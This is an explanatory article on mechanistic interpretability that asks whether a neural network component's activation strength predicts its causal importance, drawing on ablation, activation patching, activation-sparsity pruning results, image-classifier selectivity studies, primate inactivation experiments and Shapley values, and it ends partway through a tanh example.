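# Activation strength and causal importance of circuits in neural networks

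## What activation strength and causal importance mean

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many small, connected units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer writing rules by hand, adjusts the strengths of the connections, often billions of them, until the outputs are good. It is hard to tell from the outside how the finished program works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by tracing particular behaviours to particular parts of the network.

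The parts of a network that respond most strongly are an obvious place to look first, but strong activity alone doesn't show that they produce the output. For example, a group of units could be strongly active whenever a language model answers a question about geography without supplying the answer. Neuroscientists have long inferred what parts of the brain do from their activity, and they have grown wary of doing so. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare neuroscience with research on artificial neural networks and note that a record of how each neuron responds to an input often fails to explain how the whole system computes.

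The claim examined here is that a weakly active part, or one whose work another part duplicates, may have a large influence through the rest of the network, while a strongly active part may matter little. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, report an example of a weakly active but influential unit. In a small network that predicts a chaotic time series, the activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, close to a flat line on the plot, yet its contribution to the output was large.

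A component is any part of a network that can be singled out and changed. Its activation strength is the size of its own signal, measured without looking at anything downstream. Its causal importance is how much a chosen measure of the network's output changes when an experimenter changes the component in a specified way. The question is whether activation strength predicts causal importance, or whether causal importance has to be measured by intervening.

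### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes numbers from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks just turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Neurons that compute at the same stage form a layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curves at a particular angle. These neurons take input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between the two are arranged in the shape of a curve.

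Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. Every layer takes it in, computes something and adds the result back. If z is the stream at one token, layer l changes it like this:

z(l) = z(l−1) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

The MLP is a block of ordinary neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum in the residual stream and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it.

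The attention output comes from several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, takes a weighted mixture of information from their streams, and adds that mixture to the current token's stream. One set of the head's parameters determines these weights, and another determines what information the head copies.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". To check a proposed circuit, researchers typically disable everything outside it and see whether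 the behaviour survives. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, automates this procedure. Calling something a circuit is therefore a causal claim. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this explicit by including the phrase "under specified interventions" in its definition, which does not depend on how strongly the components activate.

### What lies downstream

"Global dynamics" means everything that happens to a signal after it leaves the component, which in a transformer is the computation in all later layers. Every layer adds its output to the same stream, so a head in layer 3 feeds layer 30 as directly as it feeds layer 4, a point *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes from Elhage and colleagues. The head's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, and attention can carry it to other tokens.

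A recurrent network uses the same units again at every time step, so there "downstream" means later in time. The network that Fakhar and colleagues studied updates its state x as follows, where u is the input, y the output, each W a table of weights, f a squashing function and λ a leak rate:

x(t) = (1 − λ)·x(t−1) + f(W_in·u(t) + W·x(t−1) + W_fb·y(t−1))

A small deviation in one unit at time t−1 affects the units it connects to at time t and also returns through the output as feedback. Deviations can fade or grow in this loop. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports an example in a network that tracks location. The sixth-ranked direction of variation in the network's activity accounted for only 4.1% of the variance, but holding it fixed cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. Activity stayed within its normal range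 throughout, so the drop is unlikely to have come from pushing the network into states it never visits.

### Measuring an effect by intervening

To measure importance, an experimenter overwrites a component's activation while the network runs and compares the result with an undisturbed run. Write x for the input, Y for the output measure (the logit of the right answer, say), A for the component's activation and a′ for the value forced on it. Then

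effect = Y(x | do(A = a′)) − Y(x)

The "do" is standard notation in the study of causality. It marks a value that somebody has set, rather than one the network computed.

Ablation sets a′ to something uninformative, such as zero or the component's average over many inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) compares it to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer a brain region's function from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Activation patching is more selective because it takes a′ from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Zeroing a component may hurt that answer because the component handles English, statements of fact or this particular landmark. To test for the landmark, an experimenter can run the model on "The Louvre is in", insert the component's activation into the Colosseum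 run and check whether the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift suggests that the component helps process it. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out components that track language. A patching result therefore applies to the contrast between the chosen prompts and provides little evidence about other kinds of input.

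A component's measured causal importance depends a good deal on the choice of intervention. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six decisions involved in any ablation, including the replacement value and the token positions. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealised model that patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same component.

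The formula above gives the total effect if all later components are free to respond to the change. The direct effect comes from making the same change while holding every other component at the value it had in the undisturbed run:

direct effect = Y(x | do(A = a′, all others = their normal values)) − Y(x)

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the component's direct effect for most prompts and layers in a language model with 7 billion parameters, partly because later layers made up some of the loss. One would expect the total effect to be larger, since ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt whatever depends on it.

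Path patching is activation patching confined to chosen connections. Suppose component A affects the output C, and component B sits between them. Patching only the direct connection from A to C shows whether A acts on C directly as well as through B, which ordinary patching of A cannot show.

### An example with two components

Suppose a network's output is y = 10a + 0.1b, and a particular input gives a = 0.2 and b = 5, so y = 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. Setting a to zero lowers y by 2.0, while setting b to zero lowers it by 0.5, so b contributes a quarter as much as a even though it is 25 times as active. The difference comes from the outgoing weights, 10 and 0.1, which recording only a and b does not reveal.

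The scale of b is also partly arbitrary. If we divide b by 100 and multiply its outgoing weight by 100, the output stays the same for every input, but the formula becomes y = 10a + 10b. On the input above, b is now 0.05, so a is four times as active as b and contributes four times as much to the output. Activation ranks these two components correctly when their outgoing weights are similar, but is unreliable when the weights are far apart. Only measurements on real networks can show whether training tends to keep such weights similar.

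At the original scale, b might also feed a later component, c = 0.4b, so that y = 10a + 0.1b + 2c. On the same input, c = 2 and y = 6.5. Removing b while holding c fixed still lowers y by 0.5, which is the direct effect. If c is free to change, removing b lowers y by 4.5, which is the total effect. b is now more than twice as important as a by total effect, but only a quarter as important by direct effect. The activation ranking therefore matches the ranking by total effect, though for reasons unrelated to the size of b.

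### Which strength, and importance for what

Researchers use at least four readings of activation strength:

- size, usually the average absolute value of the activation;
- variance, or how much the activation moves from one input to another;
- firing frequency, the share of inputs on which the component is active at all;
- selectivity, or how well the activation separates one kind of input from the rest.

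An experimenter can measure causal importance on one input or average it over thousands, and can measure it for one behaviour or for overall loss, the error score that training is designed to reduce.

These choices can reverse which component looks stronger or more important. Take y = 10a + 0.1b again, and suppose that b equals 5 on every input while a equals 0.2 on one input in a hundred and zero otherwise. Then b is far stronger by size and by frequency, but has no strength by variance because it never changes. Setting each component to zero and averaging the effect over all inputs makes b look more important, at 0.5 against 0.02, but a is four times as important on the inputs where it fires. Replacing b with its average instead of zero changes nothing, because b always equals its average.

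Definitions matter in real networks too. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) found that the average activation of MLP neurons rises with depth for prompts on a range of subjects, which makes raw size hard to compare across layers. Ranking neurons by size over the whole model would tend to favour those in later layers, whatever the subject.

A component's selectivity can also differ from its measured effect. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) gives each neuron two scores. One is the average fall in the log-probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to zero. The other is how much knowing the neuron's activation, sorted into one of eight bins, reduces uncertainty about whether a prompt concerns network information. This second score involves no intervention, and the two can disagree because they measure different properties of the activation. In *Weber's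 Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), a study of how language models compare magnitudes, the late layers represented magnitude in a clear geometric order but had no causal role in the comparison. Layer 5 showed only modest order, yet patching along its magnitude direction had a small effect, changing the answer's probability by 0.028 against a baseline of 78.6%, while a random direction changed it by only 0.007.

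A unit's measured importance depends heavily on the output measure. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) compares two earlier studies that ablated single units in image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity did not predict how much it contributed to generalisation, meaning performance on new images. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each class and found that a few units dominated the accuracy of particular classes. Such a unit could look dispensable when accuracy is averaged over all classes. Fakhar and colleagues draw a similar distinction using an orchestra, where asking which notes a player contributed is different from asking how much the player improved the performance.

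Researchers sometimes use weight size as a stand-in for importance, with mixed results. Unlike activation strength, weight size stays the same for every input. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found almost no correlation between weight size and importance in a network with about 50 neurons, just enough for its task. The correlation was higher in larger networks, and it was high regardless of network size when training penalised large weights.

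### Four positions

Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about how far strength predicts importance. Their views fall into four broad positions.

- Strong activation is a good enough guide in practice, at least for deciding which components to examine or keep.
- Activity does not reveal contribution, because later processing transforms each signal on its way to the output, a view that Fakhar and colleagues share with Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition (CODEC)*.
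- Activation becomes informative once it is combined with a measure of downstream sensitivity, such as the size of a neuron's outgoing weights, by which *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies it.
- Importance depends on which other parts are working, so that patching one attention head cannot in general show whether its effect would hold if another head changed, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) argues.

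## The case for using strong activation as a guide

The argument for trusting activation strength starts from the arithmetic of a single layer. An MLP's output is a sum with one term per neuron (plus a constant, in some models):

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector of outgoing weights, which has length ‖wᵢ‖. Setting aᵢ to zero deletes one term and changes the layer's output by a vector of length |aᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖. If every neuron's outgoing weight vector had the same length, ranking neurons by activation would also rank them by how much they add to the residual stream.

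If a neuron's activation is already zero on a given input, zero ablation doesn't change the network's output for that input. This applies to most neurons in networks that use ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of MLP activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that uses a squared version of ReLU. In a much smaller model, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. Someone searching for a circuit in Nemotron could therefore rule out about nine in ten MLP neurons on a typical token without running any ablations.

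That guarantee holds only for zero ablation. Suppose a neuron fires on French text and lowers the scores of English words. It is inactive on an English prompt, so zeroing it there does nothing, but patching in its activation from a French prompt could change the answer.

### Skipping small activations

Most current language models use smoother activation functions than ReLU. These functions rarely output exactly zero, so it matters whether a small activation can be dropped almost as safely as a zero. Engineers have tested this extensively because a computer can save time by skipping the weights that a zero activation would multiply.

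In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) ran the test on three families of models. In each layer, they kept the largest activations until their absolute values added up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. They then looked for the largest fraction they could zero while keeping 99% of the model's original accuracy, averaged over nine tasks. In Google's Gemma 3 family, they could zero 50% of MLP neuron activations in the 1-billion-parameter model, 74% in the 27-billion-parameter model, and 84% in a version of the larger model trained to follow instructions. Larger Llama and Qwen models also tended to tolerate more zeroing, though the trend was less steady.

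The result depends on which number counts as the activation. In these models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When Szatkowski and colleagues ranked and zeroed the gate values alone, the 27-billion-parameter model tolerated zeroing only 53% of them.

TEAL, a slightly older method, extends the idea beyond the MLP neurons. In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) zeroed small values at the input to every weight matrix in both attention and the MLPs, using ordinary text to set a threshold for each matrix. Llama-3-8B averaged 68.1% on six tasks when intact, 66.2% with 40% of values zeroed and 63.4% with half zeroed. The 70-billion-parameter version lost less, going from 80.4% to 78.3% with half zeroed. Beyond that point the losses grew quickly. The smaller model fell to 52.6% with 65%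 of values zeroed, and with 90% zeroed it could no longer predict text.

TEAL relies on more than size, because Liu and colleagues decided how much to zero at each matrix by measuring the resulting error. But this step made little difference. Llama-3-8B scored 63.4% with it and 62.7% when they instead zeroed half the values at every matrix.

Perhaps these networks would tolerate the loss of almost any half of their activations. The obvious check is to zero the same number at random, but Liu and colleagues made that comparison only in theory. They considered a single matrix whose inputs and weights are independent and normally distributed. If one zeroes the smallest fraction p of the inputs, the relative error in the matrix's output is

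√(p − 2tφ(t))

where t is the threshold in standard deviations and φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at that point. For p = 0.5 this gives an error of 27%. Zeroing inputs at random gives √p, or 71%. The gap is so large because the smaller half of a set of normally distributed values holds only about 7% of their total squared size.

The calculation shows why size is a sensible criterion, but it can't settle the dispute because it assumes that activations are independent of weights. This excludes the case in which weak activations feed unusually large weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such activations could have a large effect, but they defend ranking by size by saying that it works in practice.

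### Adding the outgoing weights

One way to find out how often that case arises is to include the weights in the ranking and see how much it improves. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by switching off the lowest-scoring neurons for each token and layer. Scoring neurons by activation size allowed about 70% of them to be switched off with almost no loss. Scoring them by the size of their whole contribution, |aᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖, raised this to about 80%.

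Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WINA*, give a mathematical reason for preferring the product. Removing a set of inputs from a matrix changes its output by the sum of their contributions, xᵢwᵢ. If the weight lists wᵢ are all at right angles to each other, the squared length of that sum is

x₁²‖w₁‖² + x₂²‖w₂‖² + … (over the removed inputs)

and removing the inputs with the smallest |xᵢ| × ‖wᵢ‖ keeps it as low as possible. Without right angles the contributions can partly cancel or reinforce each other, and this guarantee no longer applies. Chen and colleagues therefore transform the model first, which makes the weight lists perpendicular while leaving what the model computes unchanged.

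The transformation might improve the results by itself, so they also ran TEAL's size-only rule on the transformed model. The table shows Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on eight commonsense tests. The intact model scored 69.72%.

| Share zeroed | Size only | Size only, transformed model | Size × outgoing weights, transformed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 69.52 | 69.70 | 69.59 |
| 40% | 68.65 | 69.11 | 69.09 |
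| 50% | 67.58 | 67.97 | 68.79 |
| 65% | 61.07 | 63.05 | 65.14 |

With up to 40% of activations cut, including the weights gained nothing over using size alone on the same transformed model. At 65%, it gained about two points, and the transformation accounted for the other two points of the improvement over ordinary TEAL. Weak activations with large outgoing weights therefore seem to be either rare or unimportant for these tests, at least until the cuts reach activations of medium size. The transformation also changes the coordinates in which activations are measured, and the size rule worked better in the new coordinates, so how well size predicts importance depends partly on how one defines a component.

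The size-only rule does worse on programming. Using it to zero half the values in Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, lowered the score by less than two points on common sense but by about nine on a programming test, from 50.6% to 41.5%. With the rule that includes weights, the model scored 51.8%, slightly higher than when intact. Chen and colleagues did not report the transformed size-only control for this model, so some of the difference between the rules may again come from the transformation.

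Outgoing weights describe only the next step of the computation. Gradient-based scores extend the same idea through all the later layers by estimating how the final output would respond to a small change in an activation.

### What an average score can hide

These results don't show that every small activation is unimportant, most simply because the rules for removing activations allow some loss of accuracy. Suppose a model answers 8,000 of 10,000 test questions correctly. A rule that keeps 99% of that accuracy can lose 80 correct answers. If 50 correct answers depend on one weakly active neuron, the rule can set it to zero, along with thousands of neurons whose removal does no harm, and still meet the 99% threshold, even though that neuron may be central to the circuit for whatever those 50 questions have in common.

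Losses are concentrated in particular tasks. When Liu and colleagues zeroed half the values in Llama-3-8B, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 80.8% to 78.9%, less than two points. On school mathematics problems it fell from 49.8% to 38.1%, nearly a quarter of the original score. Szatkowski and colleagues also found that the fraction of values a model could lose varied considerably from task to task.

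The contributions of removed neurons can also offset each other. If one neuron raises the right answer's logit by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, zeroing both leaves the logit unchanged, while zeroing either one alone changes it by 0.5. A test that zeroes thousands of neurons together measures only their net effect.

The methods also choose which neurons to skip separately for each token. A neuron skipped on one token may be among the most active on the next, so skipping it shows only that its activation was dispensable on that one token. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues could zero about 60% of the values entering the MLP's last matrix when they chose the values separately for each input. When four inputs had to share one choice, they could zero only about 38% for the same error. Identifying the neurons in a circuit across many inputs is closer to the four-input case.

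Small activations also matter more than their size suggests at the first few tokens of a text. Zeroing them there did much more damage than elsewhere, probably because attention heads give those tokens a disproportionate share of attention weight. When a test scored the text of the prompt, Liu and colleagues applied the method only to the prompt's second half.

### How a neuron's effect is spread over its activation range

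Many explanations of a neuron rely only on the inputs that activate it most. This makes sense if those inputs account for most of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether they do in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They zeroed its channels (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image) one at a time and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each image in a standard test set. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel and added up the sizes of the changes, whether helpful or harmful.

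The top 0.2% of images by activation accounted for 1.5% of a channel's total effect on average, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. An average image in the top tenth had about seven times the effect of an average image in the bottom half, so stronger activation did go with a larger effect, but more than two thirds of the total still came from images outside the top tenth. The relationship was much weaker near the input. In the first layer, the top tenth accounted for only 12% of the effect, barely more than the 10% an even spread would give, compared with 39% in the last group of layers.

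One channel in that last group responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. A researcher who looked only at its strongest responses would miss its response to the animals.

This experiment compares different inputs to the same channel, so it can't show whether strongly active channels matter more than weakly active ones. The setting still favours the argument from arithmetic, because a channel's outgoing weights are the same for every image, so differences in weights can't explain why the effect is so widely spread. Two more likely explanations are that moderate activations are far more common than extreme ones, and that the later layers respond differently to the same change on different images.

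### Choosing units by their response to grammar

Besides removing faint activations to check that the effect is small, as the pruning studies do, one can remove the units that respond most and check that the effect is large. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) did this for grammar in seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The study covered 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

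For each phenomenon, they took half of the pairs and recorded every unit (one number in the residual stream after one layer) at the last token of each sentence. They scored each unit by how reliably its absolute activation was larger for grammatical sentences than for ungrammatical ones, then zeroed the top 1% and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. Across all 67 phenomena, accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed a random 1%. In a separate analysis, agreement stood out because different kinds of agreement shared many of their top units.

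Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured strength as selectivity, so large activations alone wouldn't qualify a unit. To check this, they took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the selection on two separate halves of the data. The two selections shared about 1% of their units, compared with 63% to 95% for real phenomena. If the procedure simply picked unusually large or variable units, it should have picked the same ones both times.

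The advantage over random units shrinks when the details change.

| Intervention | Fall in accuracy, selected units | Fall in accuracy, random units |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the top 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| Zero the top 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Zero the top 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| Replace the top 1% with an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

At 5%, the choice of units hardly mattered. Replacing units with an average from grammatical sentences instead of zero cut the advantage from about six points to two. The models also differed widely. Zeroing the top 1% lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points but DeepSeek's by only 0.8, less than the average drop for random units across all seven models.

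Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant link between the damage from ablation and how consistently the same units were identified in both halves of the data, although the overlap was almost complete for some phenomena. The experiment therefore supports using selectivity to find a group of units worth testing. It gives less reason to trust selectivity for ranking units within that group, which is consistent with what Morcos and colleagues found in image classifiers.

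*Configurable Foundation Models* reports a similar result for broader abilities. Switching off the 5% of neurons whose activation best distinguished one kind of task, such as coding, generally hurt performance on that task most. The exceptions were the "knowledge" neurons in Llama and the "translation" neurons in Mistral, whose removal hurt performance on every task. The paper suggests that these groups included neurons that are active on almost every input.

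The random controls also bear on the comparison missing from the pruning studies. In the grammar experiment, zeroing a random 5% of units lowered the score by 12.7 points, which suggests that arbitrary damage does harm language models. If so, choosing small values is a large part of why TEAL can zero 40% of values and lose only one or two points. The comparison is loose, because Kryvosheieva and colleagues altered the residual stream itself, so the damage reached every later layer, whereas TEAL alters only the input to a single matrix.

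### Comparing components across layers

All the pruning rules above compare activations within one layer or at the input to one matrix. A circuit usually runs through several layers, so finding one means comparing neurons in different layers, such as layers 5 and 25, even though average activation tends to rise with depth.

Liu and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they decided how to divide the zeros among matrices. They measured the error that zeroing caused instead of comparing activation sizes across matrices. In each block (one attention layer and the MLP after it), they started with nothing removed, tried zeroing a little more at each matrix, kept the change that caused the least error in the block's output, and repeated the process. In Llama-3-70B, with half of all values zeroed, they zeroed 50 to 60% of the inputs to attention's output matrix in the first blocks, but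 80 to 90% in the middle of the model. They gave every block the same overall share of zeros, so even with this procedure they never had to decide whether an activation in one block mattered more than an activation in another.

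## The case that activity does not reveal contribution

Liu and colleagues used measured error only to compare matrices. The opposing view is that importance must always be measured by effect, even within a single layer. Melander and colleagues explain why with two terms from neuroscience. A neuron's receptive field is the set of inputs it responds to, and its projective field is its effect on what follows. Recording activations captures only the receptive field.

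### Decision signals in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists encountered this problem in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the parietal cortex. When a monkey judges which way a pattern is moving and answers by looking at one of two targets, the firing rates of LIP neurons gradually rise or fall, and they change faster when the motion is stronger. This looks like a running total of the evidence, which led to a model in which LIP adds up motion signals from the middle temporal area (MT) until the animal decides.

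In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) studied two brain areas, LIP and MT, in two monkeys judging the direction of motion. They first measured choice probability, which is how well changes in a neuron's firing predict the animal's choice when the stimulus stays the same. A value of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT. They then silenced each area with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion by 68.5%. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Ranking the two areas by choice probability would have put them in the wrong order of causal importance.

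The drug did work in LIP. Electrode recordings showed that the neurons had gone quiet, and when the monkeys were free to look at either target, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other areas had taken over, but found no recovery within or across sessions. Placing both targets on the affected side, to reduce any help from LIP in the other hemisphere, made no clear difference either.

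Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did find an effect, which they reported in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue and analysed the first 100 trials separately. All four of their monkeys made fewer choices towards the affected side. In most sessions this bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly disappeared by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. They concluded that LIP normally plays a part in the decision and that other areas can learn to replace it. The earlier result still shows that monkeys can do the task without much of LIP, but no longer that LIP's activity has no influence.

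Two signals recorded in the same place can also predict behavior equally well but have different sources. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, recorded voltage fluctuations in MT and in V4, another visual area. These fluctuations reflect both the input an area receives and the firing of its own neurons. Fast fluctuations (70–150 Hz) and slower ones (30–70 Hz) predicted the monkeys' choices about equally well, with choice probabilities of 0.521 and 0.526. After muscimol silenced the local neurons, the fast signal fell to chance (0.501), while the slower one stayed at 0.521. The slower signal therefore didn't depend on local firing and probably came from elsewhere in the brain, which its correlation with choices could not have revealed.

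### Selective units in image classifiers

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can remove exactly one unit and the rest of the network can't relearn the task unless someone trains it again. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ran this test on three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for small photographs in ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer network for photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They gave each unit a score for class selectivity,

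selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Removing more selective units did not consistently do more damage, though it should have if those units did most of the classifying. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective units was no more harmful than removing others.

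This is strong evidence against using selectivity to predict overall damage, but weaker evidence about activation size. Selectivity is a ratio, so a unit that averages 0.001 for cats gets the same score as one that averages 10, if both average zero for everything else. Removing one unit at a time can also miss an important signal if several units carry it.

Morcos and colleagues measured damage over all classes together. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring it separately for each class. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered its overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional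 layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Removing more selective units did less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the class each removal hurt most. Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-hit class from a unit's selectivity for each class. It was right 38% of the time, with 365 classes to choose from.

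With only 200 test images per class, the worst-hit of 365 classes will show some drop in accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by also removing random mixtures of units, which did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing single units did. Selectivity therefore helps predict where the damage will fall, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the damage, since the prediction was wrong for most units. The size of a unit's weights, which is calculated without using its activations, predicted both kinds of damage.

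Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that removing single units couldn't settle the matter, partly because of duplication and partly because the network had trained with every unit in place. They changed the training instead, by adding a term to the quantity that it minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy close to the original 51.6%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% at α = 5. The penalised networks were also checked to make sure they hadn't simply moved the selectivity from single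 units to combinations of units.

Networks can therefore learn to classify images well with much less selectivity than they normally develop. But this doesn't show which units an ordinary network relies on, because a network trained with a penalty on selectivity is a different network. The ordinary network could still depend on its selective units.

Unlike these three studies, *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) considered selectivity and activation size together, using four image classifiers. For each class of image, the researchers sorted the units in a layer into 16 equal groups by selectivity for that class and by average activation. They then zeroed one group at a time and recorded how many places the right class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

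In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage on average. In AlexNet, it did far more damage than removing the groups next to it. The size of the effect varied a lot between classes. Removing this group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the rank of bookcases by almost 300 places, while juncos (a kind of small bird) never fell by more than 60, no matter which group Hayne and colleagues removed or from which layer.

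This is the best result for activation strength in the dispute, though the design favored it in two ways. Hayne and colleagues defined selectivity as a difference between average activations instead of a ratio, so a weakly active unit couldn't score highly. Zeroing a strongly active unit is also usually a bigger change than zeroing a weakly active one. Replacing each unit's activation with its average would have shown how much of the damage came from removing information about the image and how much from the size of the change.

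The same experiment also produced evidence on the other side. Some groups responded less to the target class than to other classes. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's activations) could accurately recognise the target class from these groups, but removing them had no effect on the network's ability to identify it.

### Sharing out credit with the Shapley value

Removing units one at a time understates their importance when several of them share the same work. Removing them as a group avoids this but doesn't show how much each member contributed. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed as a way to divide a joint payoff fairly, deals with both problems.

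Let v(S) be the network's output when only the components in the set S are working. Adding component i to that set changes the output by

Δᵢ(S) = v(S with i) − v(S)

Now imagine assembling the network one component at a time. The Shapley value of i is the average of this change over all N! orders in which one could add the N components:

φᵢ = (1/N!) × [sum over all orders of Δᵢ(components added before i)]

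Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two components is working and 0 if neither is. Removing just one doesn't change the output, so single ablations make both look useless. The Shapley value gives each component 0.5, the average of the 1 it adds when it comes first and the 0 it adds when it comes second.

The two values add up to 1, the full output. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output of the complete network and the output with every component removed. Fakhar and colleagues compare this to three friends splitting a 30-dollar bill with nothing left over. A value can be negative if a component makes the output worse on average.

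The main drawback of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires. A network of 36 units has about 4 × 10⁴¹ possible orders, so researchers estimate the average from a random sample. The Shapley value also averages over many heavily damaged versions of the network, where a component may behave quite differently than it does in the intact one. It's a reasonable way to divide credit among components, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one component from the intact network.

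### From simple sums to a recurrent network

Fakhar and colleagues used the Shapley value to find out when activity and contribution differ. They fed 30 waves of different heights and frequencies into a single artificial neuron and calculated each wave's contribution to the output at every moment.

When the neuron added the waves together, each wave's contribution equalled its activity. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution also doubled, so it no longer equalled activity but still correlated perfectly with it. Recording activity is therefore enough to reveal contribution in a purely additive system.

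In the third case, the neuron passed the sum through tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This distorted the contributions, but differently than if each wave had gone through tanh separately. Tanh flattens out for large totals, so the effect of one input depends on the others. For example, suppose the output is tanh(a + b) and a is always 0.5.

| b | Fall in output when a is removed | Shapley value of a |
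|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.23 |

The activation of *a* is the same in every row, but from the top row to the bottom row its Shapley value halves and the effect of removing it almost disappears.

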